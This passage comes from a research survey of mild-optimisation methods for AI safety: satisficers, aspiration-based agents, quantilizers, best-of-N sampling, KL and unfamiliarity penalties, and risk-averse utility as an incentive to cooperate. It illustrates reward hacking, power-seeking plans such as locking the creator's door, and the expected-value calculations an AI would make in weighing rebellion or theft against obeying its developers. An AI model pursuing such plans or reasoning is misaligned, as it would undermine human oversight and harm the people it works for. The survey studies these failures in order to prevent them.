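An agent with the first property would not turn itself into a maximiser or build one. The second property would stop it from defending its paperclips at any cost. A commenter objected that an ordinary satisficer might be idle while it was safely above its threshold, but would use everything it had against an opponent that threatened to push it below it. Armstrong agreed, and said that his agent's threshold should depend on how hard the goal was to achieve.

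The list specifies such an agent but does not explain how to build one. One commenter suggested having the agent consider plans roughly in order of effort and harmful side effects, starting with the lowest, and take the first that is good enough. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would try adjusting the curtains before considering launching a satellite to block the sun. Someone would still have to provide the measure of side effects, because effort is a poor guide to harm.

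Another approach is to set an upper limit as well as a lower one. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this target would refuse to become a clip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many clips. But the limits apply to the expected number, so they still allow the gamble on 10¹⁰¹ clips, which yields ten on average.

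### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed the two-sided target into a planning method. He argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024) that nobody can define human welfare well enough for a powerful AI to maximise it safely, so powerful AIs should not maximise anything. He considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient.

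Some readers doubted that an agent could avoid maximising, since any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising some function. Heitzig agreed that such a function always exists. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for the program's actual output and 0 for every other output. But the program need not have searched for a maximum, and he wants to avoid that search.

Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) worked out the method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The agent's target, which they call an aspiration, is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some quantity, with no assumption that more is better. The agent carries this target from each decision to the next, adjusting it along the way.

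Suppose an agent works one session in the morning and one in the afternoon. In each session it can rest and make no clips, bend wire by hand and make 6, or run a machine and make 10. Its target for the day is an expected total of 9 to 11.

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each point. It can make 0 to 10 clips in the afternoon, so if it works by hand in the morning, the day's total can be anything from 6 to 16.
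2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designers like. Suppose it picks working by hand. The target of 9 to 11 fits inside the range of 6 to 16, so the agent can take this action and keep its target.
3. It makes 6 clips and passes on a target of 3 to 5 for the afternoon.
4. No action in the afternoon produces 3 to 5 clips. If the candidate is again working by hand, which makes 6, the agent has to balance it with an action that falls short. It works by hand with probability 5/6 and rests with probability 1/6, for an average of 5 clips.

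The agent averages 11 clips a day, which is within its target of 9 to 11. But it makes 12 clips on five days out of six and 6 on the other, so its daily total is never within the target. The method guarantees only the average, although designers can add a preference for actions that make the total vary less.

When the result of an action is uncertain, the agent gives each possible next situation s its own target range E(s). These ranges have to satisfy

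Σ P(s) × (g(s) + E(s)) ⊆ E(a)

where P(s) is the probability of situation s, g(s) is what the agent gains on the way there, E(a) is the target for the action it has just chosen, and ⊆ means "lies inside". To find each range, the agent notes how far the middle of E(a) lies between the lowest and highest totals that the action allows. It centres the new target at the same relative position in the next situation's range, and narrows the target if it does not fit.

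This rule solves Sally's problem. Before the toss she can expect between 8.5 and 9 clips, so her target of nine is at the top of the range. The rule therefore keeps her target at the top of the range after the toss, which is eight clips if she loses and ten if she wins. She turns down the nine clips and remains the same kind of agent.

The method also works with several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The possible combinations of expected totals form a many-sided region. To save computation, the agent uses a simpler shape inside this region, such as a triangle for two quantities. The corners of that shape are the expected totals of a few fixed policies. The quantities can also be probabilities of events. In the workshop, designers could ask for at least a 0.9 probability of ten clips and at most a 0.01 probability of a broken vase, but they would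 have to anticipate the risk to the vase.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets its target in expectation if the target is achievable, the agent's model of the world is correct and finite, and the agent never returns to an earlier state. Numerical tests on small random problems suggest that the search for the fixed policies takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of quantities. These tests measured how much computation the search needed and did not examine whether the agents were safer.

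Heitzig says that his group sets the required probability of success well below 100%, so that meeting the target does not mean maximising the chance of success. This removes the workshop agent's incentive to guard its clips or keep recounting them. It does not prevent drastic plans, even with an upper limit. Suppose the target for the probability of ten clips is 0.90 to 0.98, and the plan that breaks the vase and locks the door has a probability of 0.995. That is too high, but the agent can meet the target by choosing randomly between that plan and starting late, which has a probability of 0.40. It could then break the vase and lock the door about 97% of the time.

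The agent's safety therefore depends mainly on how it picks candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that are close to what people usually do, and avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, because that would be another form of optimisation. They also recommend choosing somewhat randomly among adequate actions, because they think a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

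That may be true of small steps, but it is doubtful for whole plans. Two of the three acceptable plans in the workshop break the vase, and Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer locks the door so often because it chooses final outcomes at random. When a reader argued that agents with any kind of goal would tend to seek power, Heitzig replied that he had not seen a formal argument that non-maximising agents would do so as readily as maximisers. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is such an argument for agents that look only at expected utilities, wherever its symmetry assumption holds. The same argument would apply to an aspiration-based agent that picked its candidates by expected totals alone, but not to one that also compared its actions with what people usually do, because that agent's choices would no longer depend only on expected utility.

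## Quantilizers and limited optimisation

An agent can choose its actions solely by comparing them with what people usually do. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

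The base distribution gives each action a probability, such as how likely a worker would be to take it. The quantilizer then chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by their expected utility on the proxy.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

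Suppose that out of 1,000 workers in the paperclip workshop, 300 would start late, 690 would walk round the vase, 9 would go straight through it, and 1 would go through it and lock the creator's door. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top 100, which are the one who locks the door, the nine who only break the vase, and 90 of those who walk round it. It then picks one of the 100 at random, so it walks round the vase 90% of the time.

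| Agent | Chance of a broken vase | Expected utility by the proxy | Expected utility by the designers' own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the workers (q = 1) | 1% | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.7 | 1.4% | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 0.981 | 0.921 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 0.991 | 0.391 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.995 | −0.505 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from dropping the late starts, which q = 0.7 already does. Lowering q further adds almost nothing to the proxy score and does increasing damage.

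### The limit on harm

Let the harm c(a) of an action a be the amount by which the proxy overrates it. In the workshop this is 0.5 for breaking the vase and 1.5 for breaking it and locking the door. Let γ(a) be the action's base probability and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If harm is never negative, the proof of Taylor's main result takes three lines:

- Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, because the quantilizer either drops an action or divides the probability it keeps by q.
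- Q(a) × c(a) ≤ γ(a) × c(a)/q, because c(a) is not negative.
- Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a), by adding up over all the actions.

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The workers' expected harm is 0.009 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1.5 = 0.006, so the limit is 0.06 with q = 0.1 and 0.6 with q = 0.01. The agents in the table reach both limits exactly, because every harmful plan is at the top of the ranking. If harm were unrelated to the proxy score, the quantilizer would do no more harm on average than the workers.

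This works even if the designers haven't thought of vases, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution rarely do damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making people die of something else first. Few people would do this or hand the task to a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do either.

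### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that, among rules that protect equally well against unknown harm, a quantilizer gets the highest expected utility on the proxy. Suppose designers require an agent's expected harm to be at most ten times the base distribution's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. The agent must then keep every action within ten times its base probability, because any action that exceeds this limit could be the only harmful one, which would break the requirement. Within this limit, the agent maximises expected utility by acting as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which gives the top-ranked action ten times its base probability, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

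The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- No action is better for the designers than the proxy indicates, so harm is never negative.
- The designers have no other information about which actions are harmful.
- The agent makes a single choice.

The guarantee is also useful only if the base distribution's expected harm is small enough for the designers to tolerate a multiple of it.

The random draw protects the quantilizer. An agent that maximises a mixture of its proxy score and its resemblance to people may seem simpler, but it lacks this protection because it usually settles on one action and takes it every time. With a huge number of possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so the chosen one may become billions of times as likely as before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that these mixtures can perform arbitrarily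 badly when the actions form a continuum.

The assumption that harm is never negative can easily fail, because a proxy can leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose workers store oily rags in one of two ways, equally often. One way prevents a fire, which is worth +1,000 units to the designers, and the other causes a fire, which is worth −1,000. The proxy counts neither effect, and the expected harm under this base distribution is zero. If the dangerous way saves a few seconds and so scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will always choose it, which raises the expected harm to 1,000 units.

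Carey worked out the best guarantee when hidden effects can be good or bad:

- If hidden benefits have an upper limit B but hidden harms have none, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee. Suppose the hidden effects of the base distribution average at least −k. The quantilizer's expected value to the designers is then at least its expected proxy score minus k/q + (1 − q)B/q. With q = 0.1, that is a deduction of 10k + 9B.
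- If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits have none, either maximising the proxy or copying the base distribution has the best guarantee.
- If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

For a small job like making ten paperclips, a low limit on hidden benefits seems reasonable. The job can go wrong in many ways that the proxy ignores, but it is unlikely to do much accidental good. Such a limit is less plausible for an agent that runs a company, where ordinary decisions can do a lot of good or a lot of harm. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

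### Choosing the base distribution and q

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Designers could record what people do, or train a model to imitate them, but either source may include terrible behaviour. Suppose one worker in a million would burn down the workshop, and this scores best on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then do it once in every 10,000 attempts. That risk may be acceptable for a workshop, but not for a plan that would kill millions.

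A larger q reduces this risk but makes the agent less capable. If only one human attempt in a billion would produce a cure for a disease, an agent needs a q of about one in a billion to find the cure reliably. The limit on harm is then a billion times the usual amount, which gives almost no protection. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that people sometimes do well already than to tasks that nobody can do. Designers can sometimes make good plans more common, for example by leaving wire, pliers and a simple bending machine within the agent's reach.

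Choosing q is difficult too. In the workshop, the best value is 0.7, but finding it required knowing how much harm each plan would do. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of agents whose reward signal may be wrong, left open how a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned about its environment.

An alternative is to keep every action whose score is within a set distance of the best. With a distance of 0.02, the workshop agent would drop only the late starts and behave exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.7. This rule keeps more actions when good plans are common. But if only one action in a million came within 0.02 of the best, the agent could make that action a million times as likely, so the rule sets no fixed limit on harm.

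One critic argued that quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of letting an AI maximise but limiting the length of its output. Suppose the base distribution picks computer programs at random, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A plan that takes n bits to write then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, a maximiser limited to about n bits could pick a plan from a numbered list of random plans by writing down its number. One of the first 2ⁿ or so plans is likely to be in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and its number takes about n bits to write. The two agents should therefore get similar scores, and safety researchers have generally not been satisfied with restricting an AI's output.

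This argument compares the agents' scores but not the harm they do. Its first half also works only if every short program is fairly likely under the base distribution. In a distribution of human behaviour, a short and dangerous plan can have a probability close to zero. A quantilizer would then almost never choose it, but a maximiser with enough bits to write it down could choose it every time. The objection is a good reason not to quantilize over random programs, but a much weaker reason not to quantilize over human behaviour.

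### Repeated choices

The 1/q limit applies to a single choice. If an agent makes five choices and draws separately for each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁵, or 100,000, times as likely as under the base distribution.

This may not matter if the choices don't affect one another and their harms add up, as with five separate vases. The total expected harm then stays within ten times the base distribution's. But some harms come only from a combination of choices. Suppose a trading AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each decision as a one or a zero and runs the first million as a program. With q = 0.5, no single decision becomes more than twice as likely, yet the AI could write any program it liked.

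The agent can apply the limit of 1/q to a whole sequence of actions by drawing once from complete plans instead of drawing at every step, but this lowers its average score. Suppose the agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and its score is their sum. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If the agent draws each number separately with q = 1/8, its average score is 1.875, but some pairs become 64 times as likely. Drawing the pair together with q = 1/8 reduces the average to 1.667 and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely. Plans for a long project are also hard to draw in advance, because the agent has to decide what it would do in every situation it might meet.

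Carey trained quantilizers on whole attempts at three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy gives points for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy measures how far it leans. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which omits a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. People provided 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of them.

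Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the true measure. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, despite the abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Video Pinball, one of those two, was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. One likely reason for the worse results is a shortage of data, since with q = 0.01 only about four of the 380 pinball games remain to learn from. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on so few games may approximate one poorly.

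### Best-of-N sampling

A language model can supply a base distribution, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. Best-of-N sampling is a common way to improve its answers. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest.

Best-of-N sampling has a limit much like the quantilizer's. A response can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. Best-of-10 therefore makes no response more than ten times as likely, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Unlike the quantilizer, it reaches the full factor of ten only for responses at the very top of the ranking. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91 and the quantilizer 0.95. The quantilizer's higher average follows from the optimality theorem, because both methods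 obey the same limit and the quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under it.

The limit weakens as N grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the quality of the chosen response can start to fall once N passes a critical value. The reward model has learned to score typical responses, and with enough samples some will score highly because of its mistakes.

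Huang and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can achieve. It depends on two quantities. One is ε, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary responses. The other is coverage, C, which measures how much more likely the ideal way of responding makes its responses than the language model does. If one ordinary response in 100 is good and the ideal is to draw only from those, C is 100. For any method there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

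¼ × √C × ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is 0.1. So when good responses are rarer, the reward model must be more accurate, however much computing power is available. The loss grows with the square root of C because ε is based on squared errors, which limit large mistakes more tightly than average error does.

InferenceTimePessimism subtracts a penalty that grows as the model concentrates on responses it would otherwise rarely write. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, first raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew. InferenceTimePessimism stopped optimising for higher reward scores beyond a certain point, and its accuracy did not fall.

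### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a trained model P and a starting, or reference, model R, the divergence is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/R(x))

and training maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm measures how much more likely the trained model has made a response x, and the formula averages it over the trained model's own responses.

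KL divergence is an average, so a model can satisfy a strict KL limit and still break the limit that protects a quantilizer, which caps how much more likely any one response can become. Suppose a terrible response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and training raises it to one in a hundred while scaling everything else down slightly. The response has become 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no response more than ten times as likely, yet its divergence is 2.3, nearly 30 times as large.

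Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They split the reward into true utility plus an error. The problem arises when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In that case, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, but their true utility is no higher than the reference model's.

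For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. If the model instead produces them once in 10,000 responses, its average reward rises by at least 100, with a divergence of only about 0.0017. Rewards above ten million are rarer still, but producing them once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with about a ninth of the divergence, and the divergence required keeps falling as the model moves further into the tail.

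If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues found a similar division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, under slightly stricter conditions, for an agent that chooses at random among options above a threshold on the proxy. They describe this as a model of a satisficer, but it also describes a quantilizer. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, a quantilizer's average true utility approaches that of its base distribution as q approaches zero, because it is selecting only for high error.

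Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random strings and, for one of them, to a chatbot's responses. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string from that search 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

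A bounded reward also prevents this failure, but only if each response's reward is bounded before averaging. If only the average is bounded, a few enormous errors can still bring it close to its maximum, and the model can then move back towards the reference model to avoid the penalty. A satisficer with a threshold on expected utility accepts the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble for the same reason.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

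A KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, but a reward model can misjudge responses close to the reference model and correctly judge others further away. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to identify directly which responses the reward model could score reliably. They also trained the reward model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in its own training data. A response was "unsupported" if it contained a word that would not be expected at that point based on these data.

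A larger model stood in for human judgement in a test of the reward model. The two models agreed on which of two responses was better 75.91% of the time for supported responses but only 58.10% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The training method gives unsupported words the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other words unchanged. It avoided reward hacking at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty failed, but it has no equivalent of the 1/q limit because it allows a supported response to become as likely as the reward model can make it. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to human judges, who are less consistent than a model.

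Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a gradual penalty for unfamiliarity in best-of-N sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it has seen, so its error measures unfamiliarity. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward and chose the response with the highest resulting score. They called the method "caution". It is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate when the true value is uncertain.

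The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with up to 512 samples per question. The network had learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard has other kinds of reasoning. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
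|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Subtracting the penalty reduced the accuracy lost by taking more samples. At 512 samples, the drop from peak accuracy shrank from nearly 8 points to 1.5 on GSM8K, from 3 to just over 2 on MATH-500, and from 15.6 to 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best, evidently because the reward model was a poor guide there.

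Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer also ignored an instruction about how to present the final number. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Choosing familiar responses helps when typical responses follow instructions, but they may not do so on harder tasks.

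Yu and colleagues consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, because it penalises every departure from the model's usual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They say it avoids the decline at large N but struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block worked on both InferenceTimePessimism and the later method, caution. Yu and colleagues also proved that caution does better than best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward, under strong assumptions.

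Caution has the same limit as best-of-N, because any rule that picks one of N samples makes no response more than N times as likely as it was before selection. With 512 samples that limit is loose, and the penalty provides most of the protection. The penalty works only against unusual harm. If the workers in the workshop often broke vases, going straight through would look familiar, and neither a quantilizer nor a cautious agent would have a reason to walk round.

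## Objectives in which extra resources count for less

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Another proposal leaves the agent a maximiser but makes each extra unit of money or computing power worth less to it than the one before. Such an agent is risk-averse in resources, meaning it prefers a certain, modest sum to a small chance of a fortune. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for training AIs this way in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

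Giving an AI an objective in which extra resources count for less is intended as a failsafe in case the AI turns out to have the wrong goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has little reason to obey its developers, because they will modify it or switch it off once they notice what it is doing. It has nothing to lose by rebelling, even though the rebellion may fail. If developers paid the AI and let it spend the money on paperclips, it would risk losing that income by rebelling. Whether a wage they can afford is enough depends on how the AI values very large amounts of resources.

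### The utility curve

The utility function they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and a sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With a = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.632, $200 has 0.865 and $500 has 0.993. As wealth grows, e^(−aw) shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. Even the whole universe is worth less than 1 to this AI. Unlike a hard cap, the curve never becomes completely flat, so the AI always slightly prefers more money to less.

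The same AI would take $40 for sure over a coin toss for $100. The $40 has a utility of 0.330, and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316.

This AI is equally willing to gamble at any level of wealth, a property economists call constant absolute risk aversion. People usually become more willing to gamble as they get richer. Suppose a coin toss wins $60 or loses $50. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would refuse the bet with $100 and accept it with $10,000. An AI with a = 0.01 would refuse it at any level of wealth, because adding a starting sum s to every outcome multiplies every e^(−aw) by the same factor, e^(−as), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

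Thornley and MacAskill want this property partly because an AI that saved its wages would otherwise become more willing to take risks as its savings grew. The property also makes training easier, because a trainer can work out which gamble the AI should choose without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to earn.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and win it an enormous amount of resources W, while failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment x with probability q, and otherwise nothing. The payment needed follows in four steps:

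1. Rebellion has an expected utility of p × u(W), which is always less than p because u(W) is less than 1.
2. Cooperation has an expected utility of q × (1 − e^(−ax)).
3. Cooperation is therefore better, however large W is, if q × (1 − e^(−ax)) is at least p. This is the same as e^(−ax) ≤ (q − p)/q.
4. Taking logarithms gives x ≥ (1/a) × ln(q/(q − p)).

With a = 0.01, p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, the formula gives 100 × ln(51), or about $393, which the paper rounds up to $394. The payment depends heavily on the gap between the two probabilities.

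| Chance that rebellion succeeds (p) | Chance that payment arrives (q) | Payment needed when a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.51 | $22 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | $81 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | $393 |
| 0.50 | 0.501 | $622 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | No payment is enough |

When p is at least q, no payment is enough for an arbitrarily large W, because cooperation can never be worth more than q. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need a payment of (p/q) × W, which is 98% of everything it could seize when p = 0.50 and q = 0.51. Developers could not afford that, and the AI would have little reason to believe such a promise.

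If the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. The developers also do not need to give the AI a precise value of a. With a = 0.000001, the AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it is almost neutral towards small risks. The payment in the main example then rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI.

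Humans could also pay an AI for particular services. Suppose that proving a useful theorem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, and that the AI would keep its fee if a rebellion failed. An AI that valued every dollar equally would ask for almost 2% of the universe, but the AI with a = 0.01 would prove the theorem for $1.99. Thornley and MacAskill would also pay an AI to reveal a bad goal, so that researchers could study it, and to do safety research. If nobody can judge the research yet, they suggest promising to pay once somebody can. Delaying the $394 payment by five years raises it to about $633 at the same discount rate.

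The probability q is the AI's own estimate, and the AI may have good reason to be sceptical, because developers control nearly everything it sees and researchers often make fake offers in tests. The paper proposes that developers actually pay, build up a record of doing so, and perhaps set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to honour reasonable requests. Developers may also have to pay every running copy of the AI separately, because one copy might not care about money that goes to another.

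### Vases and small thefts

This curve limits what an AI can gain from a huge gamble, but does not by itself protect the vase in the paperclip workshop. Suppose the workshop agent receives $100 if ten clips are ready by evening and nothing otherwise. Walking round the vase succeeds with probability 0.98 and is worth 0.98 × 0.632 = 0.619. Going through the vase and locking the creator's door succeeds with probability 0.995 and is worth 0.629, so the agent chooses that. With only two possible payments, risk aversion makes no difference, because every agent that prefers more money maximises its chance of the larger one.

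Developers could withhold the wage whenever they found a broken vase. That would work only for damage they noticed and objected to, so somebody would again have to care about vases and check for broken ones.

Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. In an example from the paper, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. When the AI's risk aversion is a = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. At a = 0.1, cooperating has 0.51 and stealing has 0.63, so the AI steals. Its preference switches at about a = 0.07.

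The more moderate AI would still steal $100 if it had the same 99% chance of success, because the theft would be worth 0.63 to it. A barely credible promise may therefore be enough to prevent a takeover but too weak to prevent ordinary theft. Raising the payment cannot solve this while q stays at 0.51, because no payment at those odds is worth more than 0.51.

### Training for risk aversion

The simplest training method would offer an AI small gambles, such as a choice between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10, and reward the choices that fit the curve. The AI would receive its winnings and could spend them, subject to safety checks. Thornley and MacAskill prefer real money to a made-up score because an AI could be cautious about points and still gamble recklessly for paperclips. They conjecture that caution about real resources would affect the AI's deeper goals, because a rational AI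 that wanted as many paperclips as possible and knew what money could buy would not be cautious about money.

They also propose adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, set so that the utility of the AI's total earnings rises linearly with its reward. If each point of reward is to add 0.1 to utility and a = 0.01, the first point earns the AI $10.54 and the ninth earns it $69.31. Maximising expected reward is then the same as maximising the expected utility of the money. But because the method leaves the rewards unchanged, an AI that cared only about reward would do equally well in training, so good performance would not show which kind of AI the developers had produced.

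In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned from small gambles extends to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, using a = 0.01 to define the right answers. They then offered it gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option, labelled "Cooperate", gave a higher chance of a moderate prize.

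Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to around 70%, as did a version that included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, raised it to 39%. The researchers found similar effects in four other models from three families, but concluded that the behaviour was not yet consistent enough for a failsafe. In their workshop abstract, they gave somewhat different figures for the three training methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and said activation steering performed poorly on Qwen, so the steering result looks less dependable than the others.

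These questions are closer to gambling than to rebellion. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option gives it an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second gives it a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. Choosing the first counts as cooperation, but neither option involves disobeying anyone. A model could learn to answer such questions cautiously without being as cautious when it has a chance to escape its developers' control.

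Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote "constitutions" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as one describing the model as "risk-averse, not timid". They then trained the model, without showing it the constitution, to match the word probabilities of a copy that had the constitution in its prompt. The training situations covered subjects such as personal finance and research budgets, but none offered a menu of two options with numerical probabilities. The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters.

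On the benchmark's questions about money, this training was competitive with methods that had used the benchmark's format. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best students on the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve constitutions, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

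The training had side effects. The largest Gemma student became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In questionnaires, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards than before. That could undermine the plan to pay the AI years later for safety research. If the AI discounted future pay by 50% a year instead of 10%, the promised $633 would have to rise to nearly $3,000. Measures of general ability changed little.

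### The risk attitudes of existing models

Ordinary training may already make language models somewhat cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models in economic decision tasks and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove the effect. Qwen3-8B's 2% rate before further training shows that such caution does not always extend to enormous prizes.

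Existing models may not follow a smooth utility curve either. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which language models, like people, showed loss aversion and probability weighting (treating some chances as larger or smaller than they are). An AI that treated a 50% chance of successful rebellion as 55% would reject the $394 offer, and any larger offer at the same 51% odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with human subjects and with an agent that maximises its expected payoff. They report a contrast between reasoning models and conversational ones, so results for one kind may not hold for the other.

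### Objections and replies

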